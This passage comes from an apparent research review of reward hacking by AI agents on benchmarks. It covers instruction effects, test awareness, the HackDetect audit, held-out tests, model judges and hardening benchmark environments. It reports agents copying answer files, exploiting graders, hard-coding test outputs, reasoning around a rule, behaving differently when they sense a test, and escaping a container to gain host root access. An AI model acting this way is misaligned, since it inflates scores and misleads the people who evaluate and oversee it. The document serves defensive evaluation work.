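As Thaman says, this comparison is observational, because the two models differ in all the training after their initial training. V3's training examples may have taught it to do tasks as intended, so R1-Zero's higher rate could partly come from the lack of such examples. The relative gap also depends on the tasks. R1-Zero's rate was 23 times V3's on the standard tasks but less than six times V3's on the hard ones.

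Thaman finds that models trained with more reinforcement learning take the shortcut more often at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the Anthropic comparison is weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 3.9% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0%. This fits the pattern only if reinforcement learning played a smaller part in the newer model's training. Thaman classifies the models that way, but Anthropic may instead have got better at discouraging shortcuts.

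*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides a better test. It compares four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, on eight sets of tasks that include sales, customer service and coding. In every pair, the model trained with reinforcement learning exploited the tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on the coding tasks and 43% on the others, which makes sense if much of the training involved code.

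The smallest increase, 32%, came from a pair of OLMo models. This pair comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning because the earlier model had already learned from written examples of reasoning, but the later model was also trained on preferences between answers. In some of the other pairs, the earlier model had trouble with the more complicated tasks and couldn't have carried out the exploit, so part of the increase in those pairs may reflect greater ability rather than a greater willingness to cheat.

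Reinforcement learning probably makes shortcuts more common, but estimates of the increase range from about a third to more than twentyfold. A more conclusive experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, leak the answers to only one copy, and then give both copies new tasks with different shortcuts. It would also show whether the leaks cause the increase or whether reinforcement learning has this effect even on well-made tasks.

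### What instructions achieve

Telling agents not to cheat usually reduces cheating, especially if the instruction describes the shortcut. Roth and colleagues tested four increasingly detailed instructions. The table pools the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and shows Gemini 3.1 Pro separately.

| Instruction | Four models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 47.7% |
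| Avoid a possible "hacking vulnerability" | 17.6% | 59.8% |
| Avoid a possible information leak | 4.0% | 52.3% |
| Don't access files with solutions or tests | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Don't read the `admin` folder | 1.1% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues point out that the vague warning in the second row is the most realistic, because designers can't describe a flaw they don't know about. It roughly halved the hacking rate for four of the models, but they still hacked in more than a sixth of their runs.

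Precise instructions can also have loopholes. In one run under the last instruction, GLM-5.2 ran scripts from the folder and then reasoned that the instruction only forbade reading them.

On the hacking puzzles, a standard instruction to solve them legitimately reduced attempts to cheat from 33.0% to 18.6% of tasks. A stricter version that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced the rate to 8.5%. Fourteen models had no cheated passes under the strict version, including Opus 4.8, which had cheated the most in the baseline. Eight models still had at least one.

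Instructions worked better against web searches than against other shortcuts. Under the strict version of the instructions, the number of tasks with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which agents looked for answers in their own sandbox rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the sandbox that hadn't done so in the baseline. Agents may have been looking for a substitute for the web, although the numbers are small.

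Kouremetis and colleagues found no measurable loss of performance from these instructions. The average share of clean passes rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the standard version and 34.4% with the strict one. Opus 4.8 may be an exception, since it solved 20 puzzles with the standard instruction but only 14 with the strict one. They estimate that two runs can differ by about four tasks by chance, and this drop is larger. Still, one such drop among 22 models isn't very surprising.

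The rule in Prasad and colleagues' experiment had much less effect. Most of the 6.2-point improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose hacking rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. This rule was harder to follow than a ban on opening a folder because agents had to recognize that a statistical method was exploiting the test data. When agents hacked both with and without the rule, they admitted more often with the rule that the method was invalid (26.5% against 9.7%), but they submitted it anyway. Making agents judge the validity of each experiment didn't help. Among runs with logged experiments, 55.6% involved reward hacking without this step and 56.3% with it.

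Giving agents an honest alternative can work better. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tasks, agents are told to summarize a missing article. When the instructions allowed agents to skip tasks they couldn't do, the share that invented a summary fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it fell to 7%. A similar option was less effective for coding problems with an incorrect test.

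### Do instructions ever backfire?

Several studies report that an instruction against cheating increased it, but the evidence is weak. In Roth and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's cheating rate was 12 points higher with the vague warning. With one run per task, the standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so the increase could easily be chance. The evidence is clearer that the first two warnings did not lower Gemini's rate. In one run with the vague warning, Gemini evaluated whether using the reference solution was an exploit and classified it as legitimate problem-solving.

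Kouremetis (2026), in a shorter version of *Every Model Cheats*, reported that instructions meant to reduce cheating had increased it in four models. The full paper now treats these increases as indistinguishable from noise. The largest was in Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on seven tasks in the baseline and 16 with the standard instruction. Its sessions under that instruction were unusually long, and the increase wasn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate also rose by 8.3 points under Prasad and colleagues' rule, but that wasn't significant either.

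Telling Claude Opus 4.6 not to cheat may also have backfired. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that its cheating rate on impossible computer-use tasks was 24.0% normally and 31.6% with such an instruction. But the same kind of instruction reduced its rate on impossible coding problems from 45.0% to 37.5%. The summary gives no margin of error for these figures. When researchers test many models on several kinds of tasks, some rates will rise by chance, so a convincing case of backfiring would need repeated runs.

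### Newer models that recognize a test

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on November 9, 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported early results from an unfinished benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%.

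The low rate may partly reflect an ability to recognize a test. On one task, peralice added a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior but didn't forbid anything. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary Terminal-Bench task with an exploitable flaw that nobody had planted, Fable 5.2 did exploit the grader.

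These results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic also found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic didn't estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse.

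If a model behaves better when it recognizes a planted shortcut, experiments like these will underestimate how often it cheats on ordinary benchmarks. Roth and colleagues' folder, which appears in all 89 tasks under the same name, would be especially easy for a future model to recognize. Audits of ordinary benchmark runs avoid this problem, but the auditors have to find each exploit without knowing where to look.

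## Telling a shortcut from a genuine solution

Finding that an agent exploited a pattern is not enough to show that it took a shortcut. An agent that picks out faulty log records by their timestamps has used a real pattern in its data to finish sooner, as engineers often do. For example, a company that plans deliveries in one city every morning benefits from a program written for that city's roads, even if the program would do badly anywhere else.

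### When finding the pattern is the task

*Distribution-Aware Programming* (Koganti, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill. An agent receives 64 training instances and 32 validation instances of an optimization problem, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. It knows that the instances share some hidden structure, but it doesn't see the generating rule or the best solutions. The agent guesses the structure, writes a program to measure it in the training instances, and uses the result to write a fast solver. The test then scores the solver on 500 new instances from the same source. There are 21 such sources, called targets.

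One target has a giveaway that most benchmark designers would want to remove. Each instance is a list of 1,120 logical clauses about 280 variables, and the solver has to satisfy as many as possible. The last clause gives the values of a few "anchor" variables, and the other variables copy or reverse the anchors according to a hidden table. An agent that works out the table from the training instances can read the last clause and fill in the other variables with little or no search.

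On the three targets with this type of problem, the agent's solvers had an average quality of 1.000, the best possible. The average for all 21 targets was 0.971, and the solvers ran about 345 times faster than Gurobi, a widely used commercial optimizer. Koganti and colleagues acknowledge that such solvers may do worse if the source of the instances changes. That doesn't undermine the score, which only measures performance on instances from the same source.

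Other researchers classify similar behavior differently. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists using known properties of the test distribution as a reward hack. Its example is an agent that forces a classifier's predictions to match the balanced mix of classes in the test set. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used AI judges to look for cheating on programming problems, and its instructions to the judges call the use of test structure a "borderline case".

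These positions can be reconciled because the scores support different claims. A delivery company wants a solver that suits its own routes, while a reader of a causal discovery benchmark wants to know whether a method can find causes in data from elsewhere, where the columns won't be in causal order.

### Whether the agent still needed the skill

Shao and colleagues' definition of a valid protocol can distinguish shortcuts from genuine solutions. A score supports a claim about a skill only if the agent still needed that skill to succeed. Writing a fast solver for the clause problem requires finding hidden structure, which is what that test measures. But an agent can regress each variable on the earlier columns without inferring the direction of any causal arrow, which is the skill a causal discovery benchmark is meant to test.

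Asking the same question can also clear code that looks like cheating. In one *EvilGenie* problem, the grader expected different numbers of decimal places for different answers but gave no rule. Claude's program calculated each result properly, compared it with a list of expected test outputs, and printed it in the format of the nearest one. An AI judge flagged the program, but Gabor and colleagues overruled the judge because the list affected only the formatting.

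The weakness of this approach is that designers often don't say which skill they intended to test. Task descriptions usually specify what to produce and how the grader will score it, so the self-adjusting Core War program is hard to classify. Li and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in METR's study of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Some agents froze part of the model or stopped training as soon as it reached the target. METR needed the contest's maintainer to separate these brittle gains from legitimate improvements. If the score is the time taken to reach a target, stopping there seems to be exactly what the rules reward, so an outsider couldn't tell from the rules alone whether doing so was legitimate.

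An agent may also use a shortcut for one part of a task and the tested skill for the rest. For example, it might use file names to decide which ledgers to open and then do the accounting properly. Shao and colleagues' label "partial" doesn't fit this case, because they use it when a task has several scores and a shortcut inflates only some of them. Comparing the agent's scores with and without the file names as a clue is more informative than a yes-or-no judgment about whether it solved the task genuinely.

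### How the HackDetect audit works

Shao and colleagues turned this idea into an audit method called HackDetect. It uses the records of finished runs and doesn't rerun the agent or regrade its work. The audit has six steps:

1. **Collect the records.** For each run, the auditors keep the benchmark's specification, the transcript, the submitted files and the grader's output. They also keep a score for the same task without the shortcut, if they have one.
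2. **Reconstruct the rules.** HackDetect works out what the task asks for, what the agent may use, what should stay hidden and how the grader awards credit.
3. **Select candidate evidence.** A filter picks out events such as reading a private file or getting an unusual score. It casts a wide net and doesn't decide whether anything is wrong.
4. **Judge each candidate.** A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, examines one candidate at a time. It can open other files from the saved run but can't execute code or use the network. It has to decide whether the benchmark exposed something that could affect the score, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result.
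5. **Check the citations.** The judge must cite exact events, files and lines. HackDetect rejects citations that don't exist and compares the others with the transcript, the submission and the grader's record.
6. **Calculate the inflation.** If there is a score without the shortcut, HackDetect calculates G separately from the judge.

The judge also labels how far the agent engaged with the exposure, as "none", "passive", "active" or "engineered". A seed search is "engineered" because the agent builds a mechanism around the exposure. This label is separate from the verdict on the score. The empty WildClawBench summary is labeled "none" even though its score was misleading. An agent that deliberately reads a hidden file but gains nothing from it is labeled "active", and its score stands.

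The second and third steps matter most for detecting generator inference. A seed search opens no private files, but an auditor can look for code that repeatedly creates random number generators. The column-order exploit is harder to find because assuming an order is normal in causal discovery, so the code looks suspicious only to someone who knows how the generator arranges the columns. Shao and colleagues write that "the judge must know where to look", and the judge never reviews that part of the code if the filter skips it.

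### How accurate the audit is

Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect with hand labels on 53 transcripts from Frontier Science, a set of research questions from OpenAI. Many of the answers are in published papers, where agents can find and copy them.

| Label by hand | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from a source paper | 29 | 9 |
| Worked out by the agent | 2 | 10 |
| Answered from memory without tools | 0 | 3 |

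HackDetect flagged 31 runs, of which 29 involved copying (a precision of 0.94). It missed 9 of the 38 runs that involved copying (a recall of 0.76).

The precision is high partly because copying was so common in this sample. HackDetect wrongly flagged two of the twelve genuine solutions, or 17%. If it made errors at the same rates on a benchmark where only 10% of runs involved copying, its precision would be

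$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.76}{0.1 \times 0.76 + 0.9 \times 0.17} \approx 0.33$$

and about two thirds of its accusations would be wrong. Twelve genuine solutions are too few to measure this error rate well, though, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 45%. It was evidently much lower on some other benchmarks, because HackDetect flagged none of the 820 runs in five of the audits.

These labels concern copying from papers, so they don't show how well HackDetect detects generator inference. HackDetect also matched all 21 hand labels on a set of MLS-Bench runs, including some in which agents read a held-out file without using it. Shao and colleagues use their constructed seed search and column-order exploit to show that their categories fit such cases, but these examples don't measure how often the audit would find them.

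### What 2,385 transcripts show

HackDetect flagged between 0% and 67.0% of runs, depending on the benchmark. The rates were highest on Frontier Science (331 of 494 runs) and AutoLab (24 of 36), and no other benchmark exceeded 21.7%. The Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed, out of 960 attempts. GPT-5.5 (65.0%) and Kimi K2.6 (69.7%) had similar rates on Frontier Science, which suggests that the problem lies mainly with the benchmark.

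Several of the other figures can't be used to estimate how common shortcuts are, because Shao and colleagues preselected suspicious runs for five benchmarks, including three versions of SWE-bench. Those 478 runs make up a fifth of the audit.

The AutoLab figure counts tasks with an exposure, whether or not the agent used it. Shao and colleagues describe seven of the 24 tasks in detail, and they conclude that the agent used the exposure to get a misleading score in only one of them, the sorting-network task. In the hash-join and integer-sorting tasks, the agent wrote a genuine program. Another task's settings file has inconsistent sections that can force a score of zero whatever the agent does. The 66.7% is therefore mostly evidence of exposures, although the paper's abstract presents it as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking".

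For audits with complete records, Shao and colleagues also classified the 352 runs with misleading scores:

| Source of exposure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | 303 | 86.1% |
| Hidden state | 36 | 10.2% |
| Generation mechanism | 7 | 2.0% |
| Evaluation pipeline | 6 | 1.7% |
| Interaction feedback | 0 | 0% |

Seven of the 352 misleading runs (2%) involved generator inference. The share is this small largely because Frontier Science, which had no such cases, dominates the total. The published counts add up to 352 if they come from Frontier Science and four smaller audits. On that assumption, Frontier Science supplied 94% of the misleading runs, and all seven cases came from the other four audits. Those audits found 21 misleading scores in 557 runs, so generator inference accounted for a third of their misleading scores but only 1.3% of their runs.

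The audit may also have missed cases. Shao and colleagues rank generator regularities as the hardest exposures to detect, giving them the maximum score of 5 on all five of their scales, which include how legitimate the code looks and how well an auditor has to understand the protocol. They acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgments. They also report that the exposures they found least often tend to be the hardest to detect. But auditors will find fewer cases of exposures that are harder to detect, so this pattern could appear even if all the exposures were equally common.

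Shao and colleagues calculated G for five cases:

| Case | Basis of the comparison | G |
|---|---|---|
| Empty summary in WildClawBench | Rescored after checking that the submission was valid | 1.00 |
| Code placed where *EdgeBench*'s cheating check didn't apply | Scores from *EdgeBench*'s developers | 0.859 |
| Lookup table for fluid flow | Scores from *EdgeBench*'s developers | 0.835 |
| Causal discovery with ordered columns | Constructed test, compared with leak-free data | 0.621 |
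| Frontier Science answers that closely match a paper | Runs that don't closely match a paper | 0.447 |

Only the first and last cases come from the audited runs, and in the first the agent didn't exploit the benchmark. In the last, runs that closely matched a source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues describe the difference as the effect of removing access to the answer. However, the agents that didn't find the paper may have searched less persistently or done weaker work in general, which would account for some of the gap.

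The range of 0.45 to 1.00 therefore gives little information about typical score inflation. When Jain blocked access to copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 percentage points, or 0.14 on the same scale.

### Which tests can detect a generator regularity

Designers have several alternatives to an audit like HackDetect. Suppose an agent solves the invented log task by searching for long timestamps. The table shows what six tests would find.

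| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the agent five times on the same log | It gives the right IDs every time, so the score looks reliable |
| Generate a new log from a new seed | It is still right, because the new log has the same flaw |
| Trace where each ID came from | The IDs come from the output of a command, so they look like real work |
| Ask a model to read the transcript | The model may notice the search, but it has to realize that real faults wouldn't have longer timestamps |
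| Run a program that only measures timestamps | It gets full marks, which reveals the flaw but not whether the agent used it |
| Give every timestamp the same precision | The agent's score falls if it relied on the difference |

The first three tests can't detect the shortcut, although they are useful against other problems.

### Held-out tests

*SpecBench*, whose held-out tests combine features that its visible tests check separately, measures reward hacking in 30 large programming tasks as the difference between the two pass rates:

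$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Comparing scores on visible and held-out tests works well for detecting memorized tests. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The search procedure discarded the genuine compiler because the lookup table had a higher visible score.

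Most gaps in *SpecBench* have less deliberate causes. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because it handled each type of query separately and couldn't combine them. A large gap can even appear when the agent has never seen the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision for an unrelated project, and the compiler passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of this gap arose because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which its original test suite didn't cover. *SpecBench* counts this as reward hacking against the original suite, but the compiler could equally be described as incomplete.

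A small gap doesn't prove that a solution is genuine either. A compiler that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero, and a program that exploits a regularity found in both sets of tests also has a gap of zero on average. The 500 unseen instances in *Distribution-Aware Programming* come from the same generator as the training instances because the agent is supposed to benefit from what they have in common.

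Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little beyond an AI judge. They gave three coding agents 154 hard programming contest problems and withheld up to ten test cases for each. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three relied on heuristics that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

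The held-out tests also missed three Claude Code solutions that relied on heuristics. A typical heuristic in this experiment solves small inputs by trying every possibility and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for all large ones. This can pass if most of the large test cases have the same answer. The three solutions passed because the benchmark's test cases were poorly distributed and the held-out cases came from the same pool as the visible ones.

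### Model judges

The best judges in *EvilGenie* did very well on problems with clear rules. GPT-5, given only the problem statement and the final code, wrongly flagged one solution and had no known misses, but there were only 12 real cases. Gabor and colleagues reviewed flagged solutions by hand and only spot-checked the rest, so a solution that got past every detector would probably have been counted as legitimate. The researchers also expect judges to do worse on larger programs with more complicated goals.

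Li and colleagues tested judges on much longer records. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. The judge has to name the exact commands involved. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an average precision of 0.70 and an average recall of 0.73, while GLM-5.2 had 0.37 and 0.33.

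These results aren't directly comparable with *EvilGenie*'s, because finding the exact command is harder than noticing that something is wrong. HackBench also can't measure how often a judge would accuse an honest agent, since every transcript contains a hack. A model created 128 of the transcripts by inserting a hack into an existing one and editing the later outputs to match, so these hacks may differ from those that agents choose themselves.

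Shortcuts are easier for a judge to detect when it has a list of what to look for. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes a judge for the research benchmark PaperBench that searches agents' logs for a list of forbidden web addresses. No such list exists for patterns in a task generator's output. A judge is more likely to recognize one of these patterns if it has the generator's code as well as the transcript. The *EvilGenie* judges had neither the generator's code nor the test cases, so they could recognize a suspicious rule but couldn't check whether it matched a pattern in the tests.

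### Tracing answers and repeating runs

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) combine four checks on scores that a benchmark has already recorded. They rerun the grader on the saved output, trace the values in the answer, compare the agent's final report with what happened, and run each task five times. They applied the checks to five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks.

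The tracing check looks for each correct value in the output of the agent's commands, its inputs, and text it typed by hand. A correct value the agent typed without any visible calculation is suspicious. Every model had some passes without a traceable calculation. But Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that an invented value looks computed if the agent passes it through a program. Generator inference would be even harder to catch this way, because a seed search or a regression on ordered columns does compute the answer.

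Repeating the runs mainly shows how much the results vary by chance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between the pass, partial and fail bands over five runs. An agent with a reliable shortcut might score more consistently than one that solves the task honestly, so repeating the runs could make its score look more trustworthy.

### Changing the instances

Rerunning an agent on altered instances can measure how much it depends on a pattern. The change has to remove the pattern while keeping the intended task just as hard, so changing the seed isn't enough if the generator puts the pattern into every instance.

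In the clause problem from *Distribution-Aware Programming*, moving the last clause to a random place in the list would show whether a solver relies on that clause's position. The order of the clauses makes no logical difference, so the move would hide the clue without changing the problem or its best solution, and any drop in the solver's quality would come from losing the clue. A drop would be evidence of successful specialization in that benchmark, but of score inflation in one that claimed to measure general skill at logical problems.

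Simple baselines, such as Reisach and colleagues' sort-and-regress program, help a designer decide which patterns are worth testing. But a baseline's score can't show what other algorithms are using. To find that out, the designer has to rerun those algorithms on altered data.

A designer also needs enough instances to separate a real drop from chance. If an agent solves about 70% of instances and the designer compares separate sets of 50 original and 50 altered ones, the standard error of the difference is

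$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.09$$

so a drop of less than about 18 percentage points could easily be chance. With 500 instances in each set, the threshold falls to about six points. Altering the same instances instead of generating new ones usually makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty between instances then largely cancel out.

Both baselines and altered instances work only if someone suspects the right pattern. A designer who shuffles the columns of a causal dataset and sees no change in the score can rule out column order as the shortcut, but the agent may still be sorting the variables by variance.

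## Limiting what the agent can see

Limiting what an agent can see lets a designer remove many shortcuts without knowing which one the agent would take. An agent can't copy an answer file that isn't in its environment, or rerun a generator whose code and seed are stored elsewhere. This works well against leaked files, copied solutions and revealing settings, but it does little about patterns in data that the agent has to read.

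### Listing what the agent can reach

Suppose the designer of the invented log task builds the workspace below. The agent has full administrator (root) access and an open internet connection.

```
/workspace/seed4172_faults12/
    spec.md             instructions
    server.log          the log to analyse
    expected.json       the twelve correct IDs
    _meta/index.json    positions of the planted faults
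    generate.py         the task generator
    check.py            reports how many IDs are correct
    .git/               version history of the benchmark
```

The designer should first list everything the agent can read. This requires opening a shell in the finished container, with the agent's own account and settings, and recording the files, environment variables, running processes and network addresses accessible from it. Reading the benchmark's source code is not enough. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, warns that agents can generally read anything the build script generates or copies into the container.

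The list should also cover what the agent can change, because the grader may later rely on it. Wang and colleagues recommend considering, for every input the grader reads, what would happen if the agent controlled it.

In this workspace, an agent needs only `spec.md` and `server.log` to do the analysis honestly. The other five entries and the folder's name all help an agent skip it.

### Removing files and grading elsewhere

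The next step is to remove whatever the task doesn't need. In the hardened version of Thaman's benchmark, the agent gets a read-only folder with the inputs for the current step, a folder for its submission, and a scratch folder that the grader ignores. The harness mounts nothing else, so the agent has no protected folder to break into. For the log task, this removes the answers, the index, the generator and the checking command.

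Some designers leave the files in place and give the agent an account without permission to read them. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, advises against restricting permissions because agents then waste time on obstacles unrelated to the task. Removing the files avoids this problem.

The grader should then run in a separate environment that receives only the submission. Terminal-Bench's older method, which Bercovich describes, is to copy the tests into the agent's container just before grading. This prevents the agent from reading the tests, but the grader still runs in a system that the agent may have altered. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) argues that a stronger sandbox wouldn't have prevented the attacks it examined, because they used only access that the benchmark had granted. It proposes separating the agent's work from the grading, and reports that most tasks in two existing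 benchmarks can be converted this way.

*BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation for 223 tasks in the 3D modeling program Blender. Agents build their models in one container, and grading takes place in another. Agents can't see the 2,651 grading criteria while they work. The evaluators also render each submitted project themselves, so they don't rely only on images the agent chose to export.

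A designer who separates the grader from the agent has to decide which files to send to the grader. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) automates this choice by running the reference solution in a disposable environment and recording which files change. Only those files go to the grader, and an agent then attempts the task to check that it can still be solved. An honest agent could still fail by saving a necessary file somewhere else, so the task instructions should list the files the grader will receive.

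Agents can also break out of containers. *Who Grades the Agent?* mentions an incident at OpenAI in which agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and gain root access to the host machine. Keeping the answers on a different machine, or delivering them after the agent has stopped, offers some protection even against this kind of escape.

*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior-level software work, lists some smaller precautions. The harness stops processes the agent left running, and the grader ignores instruction files left in the workspace, which could influence a grading model. The harness takes the score from the grader's own output because the agent could have written a score file in advance.

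### Creating secrets at run time

An answer that stays the same across runs can end up in a model's training data, so the harness should create each secret when the run starts. For the log task, it would draw a new seed, generate the log outside the agent's container, and copy in only the finished log.

In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang replaced the fixed secrets in their benchmark's code with secrets that the containers generate at run time from a configurable seed. The seed has to be unpredictable, for the reasons given earlier. The developers don't report how much this change alone affected scores.

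Some secrets have to stay in the environment. In a hacking puzzle, the flag must be on the target server, because retrieving it is the task. The designer can still make sure the intended attack is the only way to reach the flag.

Values generated at run time can also guard against skipped steps within a task. Thaman's harness puts a random value in file names or intermediate results. The value changes with each instance, and the agent must carry it through to later steps. An agent that skips a step and invents its output won't have the right value.

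### Removing version history and names

The log task doesn't need a version history, so the designer can delete the `.git` folder and rename the workspace `task`. Limiting what the agent sees is harder in a software repair task, because programmers often consult a project's history. *sudo L7* keeps the history up to the starting point and removes everything later. Copying only the permitted history into a new repository is safer than deleting branches from the old one, because tags and other labels can preserve later versions.

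Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four agent benchmarks it covers were vulnerable to some degree, through leaked history or web searches for solutions. Poolside removed the history from the affected task images and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. A judging model and human reviewers then found no significant reward hacking in the company's own runs.

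File names, identifiers and dates need the same treatment. The project's name and the bug description have to stay, so the designer also has to control the agent's network access.

### Declaring and enforcing a network policy

A network policy should list what the agent may reach, and the environment should block everything else. The log task needs no network access except the connection to the model that runs the agent. *sudo L7* has the same rule for the agent and the grader.

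CAISI based its internet policy on logs of how agents had used the internet. The most common legitimate use was installing software. On hacking tasks, agents also consulted documentation and a database of factored numbers that helps with cryptography puzzles. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, while agents in hacking evaluations can install software and visit approved sites.

Letting agents install software can reopen a leak, as it did when o3 downloaded a newer release of a program to find a fix. A package server frozen at the date of the bug would prevent this and still let agents install what they need.

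The internet access policy also belongs in the benchmark's documentation, because scores obtained with and without access aren't comparable. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading transcripts.

Agents can also exploit connections inside the test environment. In three CVE-Bench tasks, the agent had to make a vulnerable application contact a forbidden server. A fairly weak agent kept succeeding at one of the harder ones, and Zhu and colleagues found that it was contacting the server directly. They changed the server to accept traffic only from the application, and success rates on those tasks fell by up to 10%.

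### The workspace afterwards

After all these changes, the log task looks like this:

```
Agent's container (no network beyond the model connection)
    task/spec.md        read-only
    task/server.log     read-only
    output/             writable, for ids.txt
    scratch/            writable, ignored by the grader

Grading container (starts after the agent stops)
    expected.json
    grade.py
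    ids.txt             copied from the agent's output folder
```

An agent can no longer copy the IDs, rerun the generator or query the checking command. But if the planted records still have longer timestamps, it can find all twelve with one search. The designer has to fix the timestamps in the generator.

### How much hardening helps

Thaman tested four measures separately and together. "Hardened boundaries" combines an external grader, strict checks on the submission's format, and write protection for the harness and instructions. "Step verification" ties each step's output to its inputs.

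| Measure | Runs with an exploit | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Randomized intermediate outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Hardened boundaries | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

If each measure removed the same share of exploits whatever else was in place, all four together would leave

$$6.5\% \times 0.80 \times 0.68 \times 0.63 \times 0.58 \approx 1.3\%$$

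The observed rate of 0.8% is a little lower. One explanation is that agents often try another shortcut when one is blocked, so a measure used alone may only shift some of the cheating to other shortcuts.

The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% before hardening to 82.8% after. Honest solutions evidently still worked, and the shortcuts had added little to the score. This is expected for a benchmark that recomputes results on hidden data, and it fits the earlier evidence that agents often take shortcuts on tasks they could have solved without them.

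Part of the reduction is automatic, since an agent can't read a file that no longer exists, so the figures don't show that agents became more honest. Thaman's monitor detects only known kinds of exploit, so 0.8% is a lower bound. The 6.5% starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average for the 13 models on standard tasks, so it probably includes harder tasks or longer chains of steps.

*BenchShield* (2026) measured exposure rather than agents' behavior. It applied isolation measures one at a time and counted the task packages still open to each of several kinds of integrity failure. A separate grading environment ended the exposure in 82% to 95% of the affected packages for four of these kinds. For leaks to the agent, hiding the grader's files alone achieved most of that reduction, which suggests that most such leaks are misplaced files. An unprivileged account ended the exposure in only about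 half of the affected packages for two of the kinds.

### Auditing before release

A designer who follows all these steps can still overlook something, and checking every task by hand takes a long time. BenchJack, an auditing tool by Wang and colleagues, automates the search for flaws. It maps how a benchmark runs its tasks, looks for eight kinds of flaw, and then writes an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under test. Running it shows which suspected flaws matter in practice.

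BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Designers should usually start with the flaws that affect every task, because a single flaw in a shared harness can make every score meaningless.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four patched benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. On those four, up to three rounds of patching and attacking reduced the share from nearly 100% to under 10%. WebArena and OSWorld reached zero, meaning BenchJack could no longer find an exploit.

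The patches failed on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where the agent and the grader shared an environment. Blocking one way to interfere with the grader left others open. Designers should therefore separate the agent from the grader before working on individual patches.

One of the easiest checks on Wang and colleagues' 30-question list is to run an agent that submits nothing. If that agent scores points on a task, the task's grader is faulty. This check would have caught the WildClawBench task that gave full marks for a missing summary.

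### Attack, repair and an honest solver

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. They told three models to pass each task without solving it and didn't show them the grader's code. At least one attempt succeeded on each of 323 tasks (16%). This measures how many tasks agents can cheat on when told to, so it is weak evidence of how often they cheat unprompted.

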